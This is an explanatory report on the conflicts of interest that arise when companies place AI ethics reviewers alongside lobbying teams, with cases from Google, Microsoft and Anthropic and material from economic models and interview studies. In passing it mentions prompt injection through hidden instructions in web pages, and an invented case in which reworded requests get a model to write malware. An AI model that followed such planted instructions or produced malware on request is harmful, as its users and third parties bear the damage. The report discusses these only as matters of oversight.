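# When AI ethics review and lobbying sit in the same corporate team

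## What do ethics reviewers and policy teams do, and what does sharing a team mean?

Companies that build large AI models employ some people to judge whether those models are safe and ethical, and others to argue the company's case to governments. In internal ethics review, a company examines its own models, products or research for harm or breaches of its published principles. Policy advocacy is work to persuade lawmakers, regulators and the public of the company's positions, and lobbying is the part aimed directly at officials. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each, at some point, put reviewers and advocates under the same executive, in the same division or in the same team.

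An ethics reviewer may find it hard to write that the company was careless when colleagues on the same team spend their days telling legislators that it acts responsibly. But sharing a team is also useful, because a lobbyist who never talks to the reviewers will eventually tell a government something untrue.

### What reviewers examine and what they can decide

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes two streams of review before release. In the first, product teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for checking between July 2025 and June 2026. Staff answer a few factual questions about each one, and the answers determine which requirements apply. In the same year, a little over 450 cases went to the second stream, which Microsoft calls Sensitive Use review. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal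 status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Software that ranks patients for access to healthcare would qualify, as would computer-vision cameras in public spaces, which might deter people from assembling.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team instead tests what a model can do. A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) described a group of about 15 researchers who run thousands of tests to see how a model could help someone cause harm, mainly in biology, hacking and autonomous operation.

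Reviewers can simply approve a product, but they often attach conditions. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for a user, went through Sensitive Use review because it acts on its own. One of the reviewers' concerns was that hidden instructions in web pages or documents could hijack the agent. The product team made the agent ask for approval before sending or changing anything the user had not already authorised. Microsoft opened it to a limited programme in March 2026, then released it generally in June. Goldman reported that the red team's results at Anthropic led the company to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, with tighter security against theft of the model and filters on questions about chemical and nuclear weapons.

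Reviewers can also hold a product back. According to a TIME investigation summarised by Hvylya, trial results in February 2025 indicated that a forthcoming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of the red team reviewed the data in a hotel room but could not determine whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days. An ambiguous result leaves more room for preferences than a clear one, because the reviewer has to decide how worried to be, and a manager's wishes can start to influence that decision.

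Companies also say they sometimes refuse outright to build or release a system. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* noted that Microsoft claimed in an earlier report to have declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. The Next Web reported that in April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. Finally, a review can produce a published finding. Anthropic's red team runs its own blog, and one of its members went to a hackers' convention in Las Vegas in 2025 to show how well Claude does in hacking contests.

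Microsoft's totals count cases, not decisions, so they give no idea how often a reviewer changed or stopped anything.

### What a policy team produces

Job adverts are a good guide to what policy teams do, since they describe the work to potential applicants. Microsoft's *Senior Strategist of Public Policy, Office of Responsible AI* (2025) describes a job that involves designing positions on AI regulation, contributing to white papers, speaking in public, maintaining relationships with governments and civil society, and preparing material to help colleagues abroad with "local policy advocacy". Microsoft's *Senior Director, Government Affairs* describes a separate post in Washington for a lead strategist on federal AI policy, who develops the company's positions and advances them in the capital.

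A policy team's work is mostly writing and talking. *Kent Walker*, the blog page of Google's president of global affairs, includes a typical position paper from June 2024, which sets out seven principles for regulating AI and endorses five bills in Congress. Companies also answer governments' written questions. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, one such answer, describes how the company tests its own models and how hard it is to test them well. Executives testify to legislatures, and policy staff meet officials.

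Much policy work has nothing to do with ethics review. At Anthropic, it covers electricity prices, infrastructure investment and export controls as well as model safety. The two jobs overlap when the company makes claims about its own technology. For example, Anthropic has told the White House that it expects "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027". Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who ran its policy division, told Goldman that this forecast comes directly from the kinds of tests the red team runs.

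### Reporting lines

A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks and pay and decide on promotion and dismissal. It need not match the organisation chart, and committees often have competing influence over the person's work. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, jointly lead its Responsible AI Council, and "champions" inside the product groups help colleagues apply the rules day to day. The council may set the rules, but a champion's annual appraisal could well come from a manager who wants the product released quickly.

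Jen Weedon, a lecturer at Columbia University who studies red teaming, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation chart shapes its incentives. That seems right, but the chart is only a proxy for whether people who lose out from a reviewer's findings can punish the reviewer. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the profession's international code of ethics, treats this as a hazard for accountants who work inside ordinary companies. IESBA (2025) includes incentive pay and the threat of dismissal over a disagreement about financial reporting among its examples of circumstances that can distort judgement.

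A manager who can block a researcher's papers has leverage over them, as does one who sets their pay. A researcher's standing outside the company rests largely on published work, and that standing lets them fall out with one employer and find another. Blocking a paper also keeps its findings from the public. The org chart can therefore be misleading about how much power lobbyists have over a reviewer. They have more power over a reviewer in the research division who needs the head of policy's signature on every paper than over one in the policy division who may publish freely and whose pay the chief scientist sets.

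### Four degrees of co-location

Co-location means placing ethics review and advocacy under one executive, in one division, in one team or in one person's job. Each arrangement brings the two functions closer together than the one before.

When one executive oversees both functions, reviewers and lobbyists keep their own managers, and their reporting lines meet only near the top. At Google, that executive is Kent Walker, the president of global affairs. Evidence Action's biography *Kent Walker* lists his responsibilities as including legal matters, government affairs, content policy and "responsible innovation". Such broad roles are not unique to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Legal Chief’s Pay Package Dipped to $29 Million in 2025* (2026) placed Walker, who is also chief legal officer, in a growing group of corporate general counsels with hybrid roles.

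Ethics reviewers and a policy team in the same division share a budget and a head, though they may work on separate floors. Microsoft's central review unit, the Office of Responsible AI, is part of the Corporate, External and Legal Affairs division, according to Microsoft's *Senior Program Manager, Responsible AI*. Microsoft goes a little further than a shared division, because the Office itself contains both the Sensitive Uses team and a public policy team.

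Sharing a team means that the same small group does both kinds of work under the same manager. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team came close to this in 2025, when it was part of Clark's policy division, a placement he called a "very intentional decision". Its members had to publicise their findings as well as produce them, though publicity is not lobbying. In March 2026 Anthropic moved the red team into a new research institute under Clark and gave public policy a separate head.

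One person can also do both jobs, as Walker's case shows. *Kent Walker*, a speaker biography from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, credits him with leading Google's advocacy on competition, content, copyright and privacy, and with chairing its AI Responsibility Council. His name is also on the 2024 paper on AI regulation. Clear cases are rarer at lower levels. Microsoft AI, the company's consumer AI and model-building arm, has advertised a research post that involves informing decisions on whether a model is ready for release, writing white papers and briefings, and working with the public policy staff. The post comes close to combining both jobs, but the advert does not list lobbying among the duties.

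### Two threats to a reviewer's judgement

Two terms that accountants use for these problems fit AI review well. A self-review threat, as IESBA defines it, is the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work, their own or a colleague's, when relying on it to make a present judgement. IESBA's example is an accountant who decides how to account for the purchase of a company after carrying out the feasibility study for it. An advocacy threat is the risk that an accountant will promote the employer's position "to the point that the accountant's objectivity is compromised". IESBA's example is an accountant who has the chance to manipulate a prospectus to get better financing.

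According to IESBA, accountants may promote their employer's legitimate aims, so long as they make no false or misleading statements, and doing so "usually would not create an advocacy threat". By the same reasoning, honest lobbying becomes a problem only when the lobbyist, or someone under the same pressures, must also give an objective verdict on what the company is promoting. Even then, "threat" describes that person's circumstances and is not an accusation, since someone can face a threat and still judge well.

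Putting reviewers next to the people who build the product raises the self-review threat. The reviewers may have helped design the filter they are now testing, or they may like the engineer who did. Much safety work is organized this way. Goldman found that the red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were closer to technical research and security than Anthropic's was, and that Anthropic kept other safety teams under its technical leadership. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy that decides when Anthropic's models need stricter safeguards, answered to the chief science officer.

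Moving reviewers next to the lobbyists puts some distance between them and the people who build the technology, but it raises the advocacy threat. Their new colleagues have a public position to defend, and an awkward finding may undermine it. If a reviewer helps draft the company's claim that its testing is thorough, and later has to judge whether it was, both the self-review and advocacy threats apply. No position inside the company is entirely free of the self-review threat, since IESBA counts even technology developed with the employer's own expertise as a possible source of it.

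### An invented example: a bad result in a week of testimony

Some real documents combine test results with advocacy. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) discusses the company's red teaming alongside its chief executive's Senate testimony and its support for the testing commitments that AI companies had just made at the White House. The evidence of risk there supported the case for testing, unlike in the following invented case.

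A company called Larkfield has been selling a language model for four months. On Tuesday, a reviewer discovers that rewording a request gets the model to write working malware in 12 of 100 attempts. Larkfield's published rate is below 1 in 100. The reviewer thinks this is serious but wants another week of tests to be sure. On Thursday, Larkfield's policy director will tell a legislature that voluntary testing is enough and that a law requiring outside tests is unnecessary. If the two worked in entirely separate parts of the company, the director would probably testify without knowing about the finding. The director would believe the testimony even though it was wrong, and nobody would interfere with the review.

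Suppose first that the reviewers and the policy team share only a senior executive. The reviewer's manager sends a memo up to the executive, who has both it and the draft testimony on Wednesday. The executive can correct the testimony, postpone it or hold back the memo. In every case, the reviewer has written the memo without a lobbyist present, and the reviewer's manager had no stake in Thursday's testimony.

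In a shared division, the policy team hears the news sooner and less formally. The head of review mentions it at Wednesday's staff meeting, and the policy director asks whether the result is final. It isn't, so someone suggests marking the memo "preliminary". The label is accurate, but it is also convenient because the division's goals for the quarter include defeating the bill. The head of the division decides the bonuses of everyone at the meeting.

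In a single team, the manager who assigned the test also edits the testimony and asks the reviewer to check its paragraph on testing. This arrangement is the quickest way to get an honest correction, because the paragraph could report the new figure. It also makes the finding easiest to soften, because the reviewer and the manager, who will write the reviewer's appraisal, can agree on milder wording before anyone outside the team sees the first version.

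If one person holds both jobs, there is no memo or meeting. On Monday she writes that voluntary testing is enough, and on Tuesday she has to decide whether 12 in 100 is a serious weakness or a quirk that needs another week of runs. On Thursday she cannot claim she didn't know about the result. An accountant who prepared the testimony would break IESBA's code if they left out the result in order to influence a regulatory outcome inappropriately. The code doesn't cover AI reviewers, though, and nobody else at Larkfield would know that anything had been left out.

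## How could a shared team distort the review, or the lobbying?

Larkfield's trouble began after a reviewer had a bad result. In a real company, policy colleagues could also influence a review earlier, when someone decides what to test, or later, when someone decides who may read the findings. Lobbyists can also search the reviewers' work for useful material, and influence in either direction rarely requires anyone to lie.

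### From advocacy to review

No company can test a model for everything, so a manager sets priorities. A manager who runs both reviewers and lobbyists knows which harms legislators are asking about and will tend to want results on those. Sometimes this improves the review, because legislators may be worried about the right harms. But a harm that nobody in government has noticed will get less testing time, and the manager has a reason to postpone tests for an embarrassing one. Outsiders will struggle to spot this influence because a test that never took place leaves no record.

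The number of attempts in a test matters as well as its subject. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 2 of every 100 attempts. A tester who makes 10 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. With 200 attempts, that chance falls below 2%. Either tester can truthfully tell a legislature that the company tested for the problem.

Reviewers also need to know how bad a result must be before they take it to a senior person. On a team that lobbies, they know which results would be awkward for the current lobbying, and they may double-check those more carefully than the welcome ones. Although this looks diligent, it can let a dangerous model pass more often without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 30% of the time. If the reviewers repeat the test only after a bad result, and believe the repeat when it comes out clean, the model passes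 51% of the time (30% on the first test, plus 30% of the remaining 70%).

Policy staff who see a draft can also soften its wording, much as the "preliminary" label softened the memo at Larkfield. For example, they might change "The filter fails against reworded requests" to "the filter could be more robust to reworded requests". The new sentence is true, but a busy executive will read it as something that can wait until next year. After a few rounds, a reviewer may start writing the mild version first, and anyone who later checks the drafts will find no stronger one.

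A policy executive who can block a paper may never need to, because asking the researchers to wait until after a vote is easier and causes less conflict. By the time the paper comes out, the relevant bill may already have passed or failed. Companies have good reasons to withhold some findings, such as instructions for making a pathogen, and researchers often agree with them. But in a shared team, the person who cites security may also have a political motive, and the researcher can't tell which reason decided the matter.

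Lawyers can also limit who reads a finding. In the United States and many other countries, a company can usually withhold from courts and regulators its confidential communications with lawyers if they were made to get legal advice. Reviewers who work in the same division as the lawyers, as at Microsoft, can easily address a worrying memo to one of them. This legal privilege protects the memo but not the facts in it, so a regulator could still ask Larkfield how often its filter failed, though the regulator would have to know to ask. Privilege may also keep the memo from engineers who could learn from it, since a company can lose the protection by sharing the memo widely. A lawyer might fairly reply that reviewers write more bluntly when they know that no plaintiff will read their memos. Companies have little reason to publish how often they use privilege this way, so this account is a guess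 based on the organisation chart.

Finally, reviewers can feel all of these pressures through their career prospects, even if nobody gives an instruction. If a policy executive decides promotions, staff will notice who gets them. Good reviewers cause surprises, and an executive who spends the week asking officials to trust the company probably prefers colleagues who don't.

### From review to advocacy

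Reviewers have evidence about the company's technology that lobbyists badly want and outsiders can't easily check. Suppose a review team runs 20 tests and the model does poorly on 2 of them. The company could give officials an accurate briefing that covers only the 18 good results if it opposes a safety law, or only the 2 bad ones if it supports the law.

How much harm this does depends on who is listening. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises a result by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. A sophisticated listener, who understands the speaker's motives, draws conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. An unsophisticated listener learns only what they are told, and so does better when several parties with opposing interests speak. A legislator who knew that the company had run 20 tests would ask about the 2 it left out, but legislators rarely know how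 many tests there were.

Critics of the industry make a broader accusation of "ethics washing", meaning that a company invents or exaggerates its interest in ethical AI for the sake of its reputation. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports that scholars have argued that in-house research lets companies "tame" ethics. They say companies use the research to protect their reputations and subordinate debates about what they should do to their own interests. A shared team makes this accusation more plausible, because the people who benefit from the reputation also manage the people whose work supports it.

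This can happen even if a company isn't cynical. Ali and colleagues draw on the sociological idea of decoupling, in which an organisation under outside pressure adopts a formal policy that has little connection with what it does. Staff may ignore the policy, or they may follow it faithfully even though it has little to do with its intended outcome. The researchers think AI ethics is especially prone to the second problem because its outcomes are hard to measure. A lobbyist can then describe the review process accurately and still leave a legislator with a false idea of what it achieves.

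Ali and colleagues nonetheless find the plain charge of ethics washing too simple. The staff they interviewed did sometimes get products changed, although success depended heavily on personal relationships. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier interview study, also reports that a few interviewees believed their organisations had moved past ethics washing. The charge is hard to refute in its strongest form, because a critic can count every good deed as more washing. A better test is whether review ever makes the company give something up, as Anthropic did in a small way when it delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days.

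Critics have since made the accusation about safety as well as ethics. Yew and Judge titled their 2025 paper *Anti-Regulatory AI: How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites it.

Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, worries about nearly the opposite problem. In late 2025, Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to disclose more, and published a detailed report on a cyber-espionage campaign that used its coding tool. Around the same time, Jack Clark described a political strategy of making AI systems more transparent and then using the findings to argue for further policies. Leicht thinks critics exaggerated when they accused the company of pursuing an agenda, because anyone who sincerely believes a technology is dangerous will expect more information to help their case, without scaremongering.

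Even if Anthropic is sincere, Leicht argues, officials who oppose its policies will discount its findings because the company has an incentive to publish the most worrying ones. That gives Anthropic an incentive to publish even more alarming findings to compensate. Leicht advises the company to give up some of its political activity, because very few organisations can say with authority that an AI system nearly caused a disaster.

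Ethics washing works on people who trust a company too much, whereas Leicht's argument concerns officials who distrust it. A company could easily have both problems, since friendly and hostile legislators read the same reports. Leicht's argument also applies to the company as a whole. Moving the red team to another division might not help much, because a hostile senator is unlikely to care which part of Anthropic it belongs to.

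### When one of two tasks is easier to measure

Economists have studied a more ordinary danger, that a person with two jobs will neglect one. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill pupils for the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test does not measure.

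The same reasoning applies to someone who both reviews models and lobbies. Suppose her employer pays her a salary plus a bonus for each task, proportional to some measure of how well she does it. If both tasks are equally tiring per hour, she will spend her next hour on the one with the better bonus. Her employer could raise the bonus for reviewing, but reviewing is hard to measure. A reviewer who prevents a disaster can't point to it as evidence of her work, and a report that finds no problems could mean that the model is safe or that nobody looked hard.

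A bonus based on a poor measure of performance depends partly on luck, so a cautious employee will want compensation for the risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this compensation is ½*r*α²σ² for a single bonus, where *r* is the employee's dislike of risk, α is the size of the bonus per unit of measured performance, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Doubling the bonus rate therefore quadruples the compensation, and a noisier measure also raises it. If the measure of reviewing is noisy enough, the employer does better to keep the bonus for it small. But then even a modest bonus for lobbying will lead the employee to spend less time on reviews.

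A manager can count lobbying meetings, endorsements and failed bills, but has no comparable way to count the harms that ethics review prevented. Lobbying is still hard to measure, since a bill can fail for many reasons.

One remedy in the model is to pay a flat wage and accept weaker incentives for both tasks. Another is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the two jobs should differ as much as possible in how easily they can be measured, even if both people are equally good at everything. They also show that an employer can encourage a task by restricting whatever competes with it, and should restrict an employee's other activities most when it can't measure the main one. By that reasoning, a company that can't tell a good review from a bad one should keep its reviewers away from lobbying.

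The model predicts that the reviewer with two jobs will run fewer tests, but it gives no particular reason to expect her to misreport the ones she runs. It would predict misreporting only if her lobbying bonus depended on the test results, as it did at Larkfield.

### The cost of searching for evidence on both sides

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) studied a different problem, in which a decision-maker needs evidence for and against a change but can't write a contract that specifies what counts as good evidence. Pay has to depend on the decision instead, because the decision is easy to verify. Beniers and colleagues explain that, as a result, two conflicting pieces of evidence cancel out, and an investigator who finds both looks the same as one who finds nothing.

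Suppose a company plans to release a model with its usual safeguards. It would delay the release if it saw only evidence of unexpected danger, and loosen the safeguards if it saw only evidence that they are needlessly strict. If it saw both kinds of evidence, or neither, it would keep to its plan. Searching for either kind takes the investigator 1 unit of effort and has a 0.4 probability of success, independent of the other search.

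Suppose one investigator earns a bonus, *w*, whenever the company departs from its plan. If she searches only for danger, she expects to earn 0.4*w* − 1. If she does both searches, the plan changes only when exactly one succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so she expects to earn 0.48*w* − 2. The second search adds only 0.08*w* to her expected bonus, because she loses the bonus when both searches succeed. She will do it only if 0.08*w* is at least 1, which requires a bonus of at least 12.5. At that minimum, the company pays an average of 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 for work that costs her 2.

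Now suppose the company hires two advocates. One searches only for danger and earns a bonus if the company delays. The other searches only for excessive strictness and earns a bonus if the company loosens the safeguards. Each earns the bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A bonus of 1/0.24, or about 4.17, is therefore enough to make the search worthwhile. Each advocate's expected bonus is 1, so the company expects to pay 2 in total and gets the same evidence for a third of the price.

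| Arrangement | Smallest bonus that works | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One investigator, with a bonus if the decision changes | 12.5 | 6 |
| Two advocates, each with a bonus for one decision | 4.17 each | 2 |
| One investigator, with a bonus for each piece of evidence | 2.5 per piece | 2 |

In general, if a search costs 1 and succeeds with probability *x*, the single investigator needs a bonus of 1/(*x*(1 − 2*x*)) and each advocate needs 1/(*x*(1 − *x*)). The single investigator's bonus grows without limit as *x* approaches one half, and beyond that no bonus is large enough. The calculation also assumes that she commits to both searches in advance. If she could stop after her first success, she would, because a second success would lose her the bonus.

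The comparison depends heavily on the assumption about pay. In the table's last row, where the company can recognise good evidence and pay for it directly, one investigator costs the same as two advocates. A later paper gives some reason to prefer advocates even then. According to its abstract, *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that pay for information as well as for decisions, and finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. This is presumably because someone who already wants the release delayed needs less encouragement to look for dangers.

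When Beniers and colleagues divided the search into two periods, they found that one advocate's early success discourages the other. Once evidence for loosening the safeguards has turned up, the advocate for delay can at best restore the original plan, which earns no bonus. The company then has to reward her for restoring it, which makes the arrangement more expensive. Letting the advocates search in turn can solve the problem, because the company can set the second one's bonus after seeing what the first has found, but the decision is then slower or based on less evidence.

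Parts of this model fit a company well. Product teams look for reasons to release an AI system, and many of their members' careers benefit when it is released. A red team looks for reasons to worry. If the red team's rewards also depend on a smooth release or a bill's defeat, the company has two advocates for one side and none for the other. The model therefore gives some support to keeping the two teams' rewards separate, wherever the teams are placed in the company.

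But many reviewers are supposed to act as judges. Microsoft's Sensitive Use reviewers, for example, weigh a product's benefits against its harms and set conditions. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, that is the decision-maker's job, and their argument for advocates depends on the decision-maker responding properly to the evidence. They don't recommend paying a judge according to the verdict, which would be absurd. Their model is also of little help in working out what happens when a judge reports to one of the advocates.

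Another weakness of Beniers and colleagues' version is its assumption that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. In a real company, an advocate for release who finds a danger has good reason to keep quiet about it. An impartial reviewer would have no such reason, which is an argument for having one even if she costs more. Companies also seldom pay reviewers according to their verdicts. A salaried reviewer whose colleagues can see the quality of her work may be thorough for the sake of her reputation, whichever way the decision goes.

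### Interviews with staff and outside experts

Interviews give some evidence of which of these things happen, although most of the interviews are several years old. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. One of the four researchers worked at Google. Their main finding was that product launches, performance metrics and constant reorganisation got in the way of ethics work.

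Several of these routes appear in the interviews, but the pressure came from product teams. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement said the threshold for raising a concern was very high. His team had to show with solid evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by restricting it, and he never saw such evidence. Another interviewee softened her wording before anyone asked her to. She rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product.

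Ethics staff also had their careers to consider. A former engineer recalled that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a serious problem one day and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as an example of what could happen to them.

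Policy executives barely feature in these accounts. If launches are the main source of pressure, moving reviewers out of product teams and into a policy division might help them. However, many people refused to take part because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, so the study may have missed the staff with most to report about policy divisions. The reorganisations, which gave the intern three bosses in three months, also make any arrangement hard to judge.

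Reviewers may also have less influence than the argument about routes suggests. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. Being unknown to product managers limits a reviewer more than having a lobbyist edit her memos.

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them did their responsible-AI work voluntarily, on top of their official jobs. Most complained that no metric measured the value of the work, and some found that performance reviews ignored it. This supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that the work is hard to measure, but the rewarded task that competed with it was generating revenue, not lobbying.

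Their study also contains the best evidence for closeness. Interviewees said it helped to have roles that work closely with legal or policy teams. Some won arguments by asking what would happen if the investigative news site ProPublica found out. Policy teams routinely worry about that kind of exposure, so they could be natural allies against an impatient product manager. But the researchers had deliberately recruited people who worked closely with product, policy or legal teams, so staff whom a policy team had shut out were less likely to be in the sample.

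Rakova and colleagues also presented their early results at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed what would help. Several groups wanted people at many levels of a company to have the power to veto an AI system, with a veto that no one could overrule. At least some companies have made their reviews more formal since then. Only a small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a mandatory assessment that could send a product to a committee, but Microsoft now puts thousands of products a year through a similar process.

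Neither study was designed to compare reviewers who report to a policy executive with reviewers who don't. That comparison would be the most direct test of how advocacy might influence review.

The evidence for the other direction, from review to advocacy, comes from people who watch the lobbying. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts in government, research and civil society. They were studying regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence produces policy that puts private interests ahead of the public's. Interviewees raised agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and "information management", one way companies shape what policymakers know, in 9.

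Most of the experts interviewed did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also stress that some industry involvement is desirable, because regulators need its technical knowledge. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They were well placed to see which information reached officials, but not how a company had chosen it or whether its reviewers had objected.

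More recent work has the same limitation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape public debate and knowledge were among the most common, along with evasion or contentious readings of the law. The researchers call the situation an emergency but don't claim to have measured how much capture there is. They also cite earlier work that lists selective publication of internal research among the ways AI companies skew the evidence. News articles are a poor guide to that practice, since journalists usually learn of an unpublished finding only if someone leaks it.

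## How did Google's AI reviewers come to sit in the division that lobbies?

Google moved its AI reviewers to global affairs, the division that handles its lobbying and public policy, in two main groups. In January 2024 it sent most of its central review team there. In August 2026 it told about 90 people at Google DeepMind, the lab that builds its Gemini models, that they would move there in early September. Google described each move as a better way to organise safety work, and did not mention lobbying in the reasons it gave publicly.

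The central team, Responsible Innovation, checked projects across the company against Google's published principles. Separately, researchers in Google Research and later in DeepMind studied the harms AI systems can cause. Google moved these groups at different times and sometimes in opposite directions.

| When | Who moved | New home |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity |
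| January 2024 | 90% of Responsible Innovation | Trust and safety, within global affairs |
| April 2024 | Responsible-AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people | Global affairs |

### The first reviewers, 2018

In 2018, Google employees protested against the company supplying AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, controversies of this kind led Google to set up the Responsible Innovation team, which Jen Gennai founded and ran. The same year, Google published its AI Principles, which set seven objectives for its AI and named four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

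Applying most of these principles takes judgment. Under one, reviewers must decide whether the likely benefits to people and society substantially exceed the foreseeable risks, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about that for the same product. Who employs the reviewer matters more when the rule is vague.

Google gave the work to three groups, though the news site 9to5Google noted that the company did not publicly name their leaders or members. Responsible Innovation, whose staff included social scientists, ethicists and human rights specialists, ran the process day to day and made the first assessment of each case. Kent Walker, the head of global affairs, described the new structure in a blog post. By then Google had completed 100 reviews, WinBuzzer reported, and some had led to changes in its research on visual speech recognition (computer lip-reading). Walker wrote that most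 cases had "aligned with the principles".

So almost from the beginning, the executive in charge of persuading governments was also telling the public how the reviews were going. His account may well have been accurate, but outsiders had little to check it against because they didn't know who had judged the 100 cases.

### Into the compliance office, 2022

Google announced in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) that it had expanded its Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. It wanted "more centralized governance across all Google product areas" and called the move a milestone. Walker's remit includes "responsible innovation", so the team came under him at some point, perhaps already in 2022.

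There is a good case for putting ethics reviewers in a compliance office. The head of a single product can't cut the office's budget, and its staff deal with every product, so when they find a weakness in one, they can check the others for it. They are also used to keeping records. But a compliance office exists largely to keep the company out of legal trouble, and ethics review is most useful on questions the law doesn't address. A compliance officer could in good conscience approve a chatbot that makes lonely people lonelier, because it may break no rule.

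The central team also relied on volunteers. By the end of 2022, 423 employees had joined a programme called Principles Pioneers, up from 75 in its pilot a year earlier. They looked for fairness and human rights problems and helped stress-test products, using the fifth of the working week that Google lets staff spend on side projects. Their own managers had to approve the time, so managers across the company had some say in how much reviewing got done.

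### More than 500 reviews, 2023

The number of reviews then more than doubled in a year, to over 500 in 2023, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Most dealt with plans to turn generative AI research into products and features. Digital Watch reported that the projects reviewed included Bard, Google's chatbot.

Digital Watch also reported that most teams did not have to consult Responsible Innovation, whereas Google wrote that it reviewed all generative AI projects. Both could be true if generative AI was an exception, or if Google was describing its practice and Digital Watch was describing the formal rule. If product teams can choose whether to ask for a review, they will ask less often when a reviewer is known for refusing things, so reviewers need to stay on good terms with them.

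A review that a team requests can still be thorough. Researchers working on Google Translate requested a review, along with fairness testing, when they built a dataset for studying gender mistakes in translation. The reviewers examined why the researchers took their text from Wikipedia biographies, how they balanced men and women, and how they covered names from outside the West. They recommended publishing a data card, which describes how a team made and tested a dataset. This was an easy case, though, because the researchers wanted the scrutiny and had no big launch at stake.

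By 2023 Google was also folding its AI reviews into its general system for managing business risk. Before launch, staff checked early product designs against existing law, "emerging legislation", technical standards and the AI Principles. This gave reviewers a reason to talk to policy staff, who know which bills are likely to pass. Google wrote that its governance teams already worked closely with colleagues in public policy and law, among many other fields. But reviewers and policy staff can talk without sharing a boss, so their need to do so is only a weak reason for putting them in the same division.

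### The central team breaks up, January 2024

In January 2024 Gennai suddenly left Responsible Innovation, and Google moved 90% of the team to trust and safety, which was part of global affairs. Digital Watch gave no reason for her departure, and without one it would be a mistake to treat it as a protest. Employees questioned whether Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly, and it was unclear how Google would now carry out the principles reviews. Google replied that the work would continue and that the change put the team at the centre of its trust and safety efforts.

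Trust and safety staff write and enforce a company's rules against abuse such as scams, harassment and the exploitation of children. Their experience is useful to anyone testing a chatbot, because they have seen what people do with a product after its release. But they mostly deal with the misuse of existing products, while reviewers applying a company's principles can ask whether it should build a product at all. Reviewers who work alongside people who design filters may start to assume that a filter can fix any problem.

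This step put most of the central reviewers in the same division as the lobbyists, by way of a safety team. Nothing in Google's explanation suggests that the company wanted lobbyists to supervise the reviewers. Still, a reporting line affects pay and promotion whether or not anyone intended it to influence reviews.

### The researchers join DeepMind, April 2024

Google organized its responsible-AI researchers differently. In February 2021, after Timnit Gebru's exit, it decided to bring them together under Marian Croak, an engineering executive, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to centralise AI ethics team amid anger over researcher’s exit* (2021). Croak and Gennai introduced the company's annual report on its principles in *Responsible AI* (2023), which Croak signed as vice-president for responsible AI and Gennai as director of responsible innovation.

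That April, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. Fortune (2023) reported that Responsible AI stayed in Google Research under James Manyika, along with work on privacy, health and quantum computing. A year later, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The announcement added that other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing. Google said both changes were meant to make responsibility and accountability clearer.

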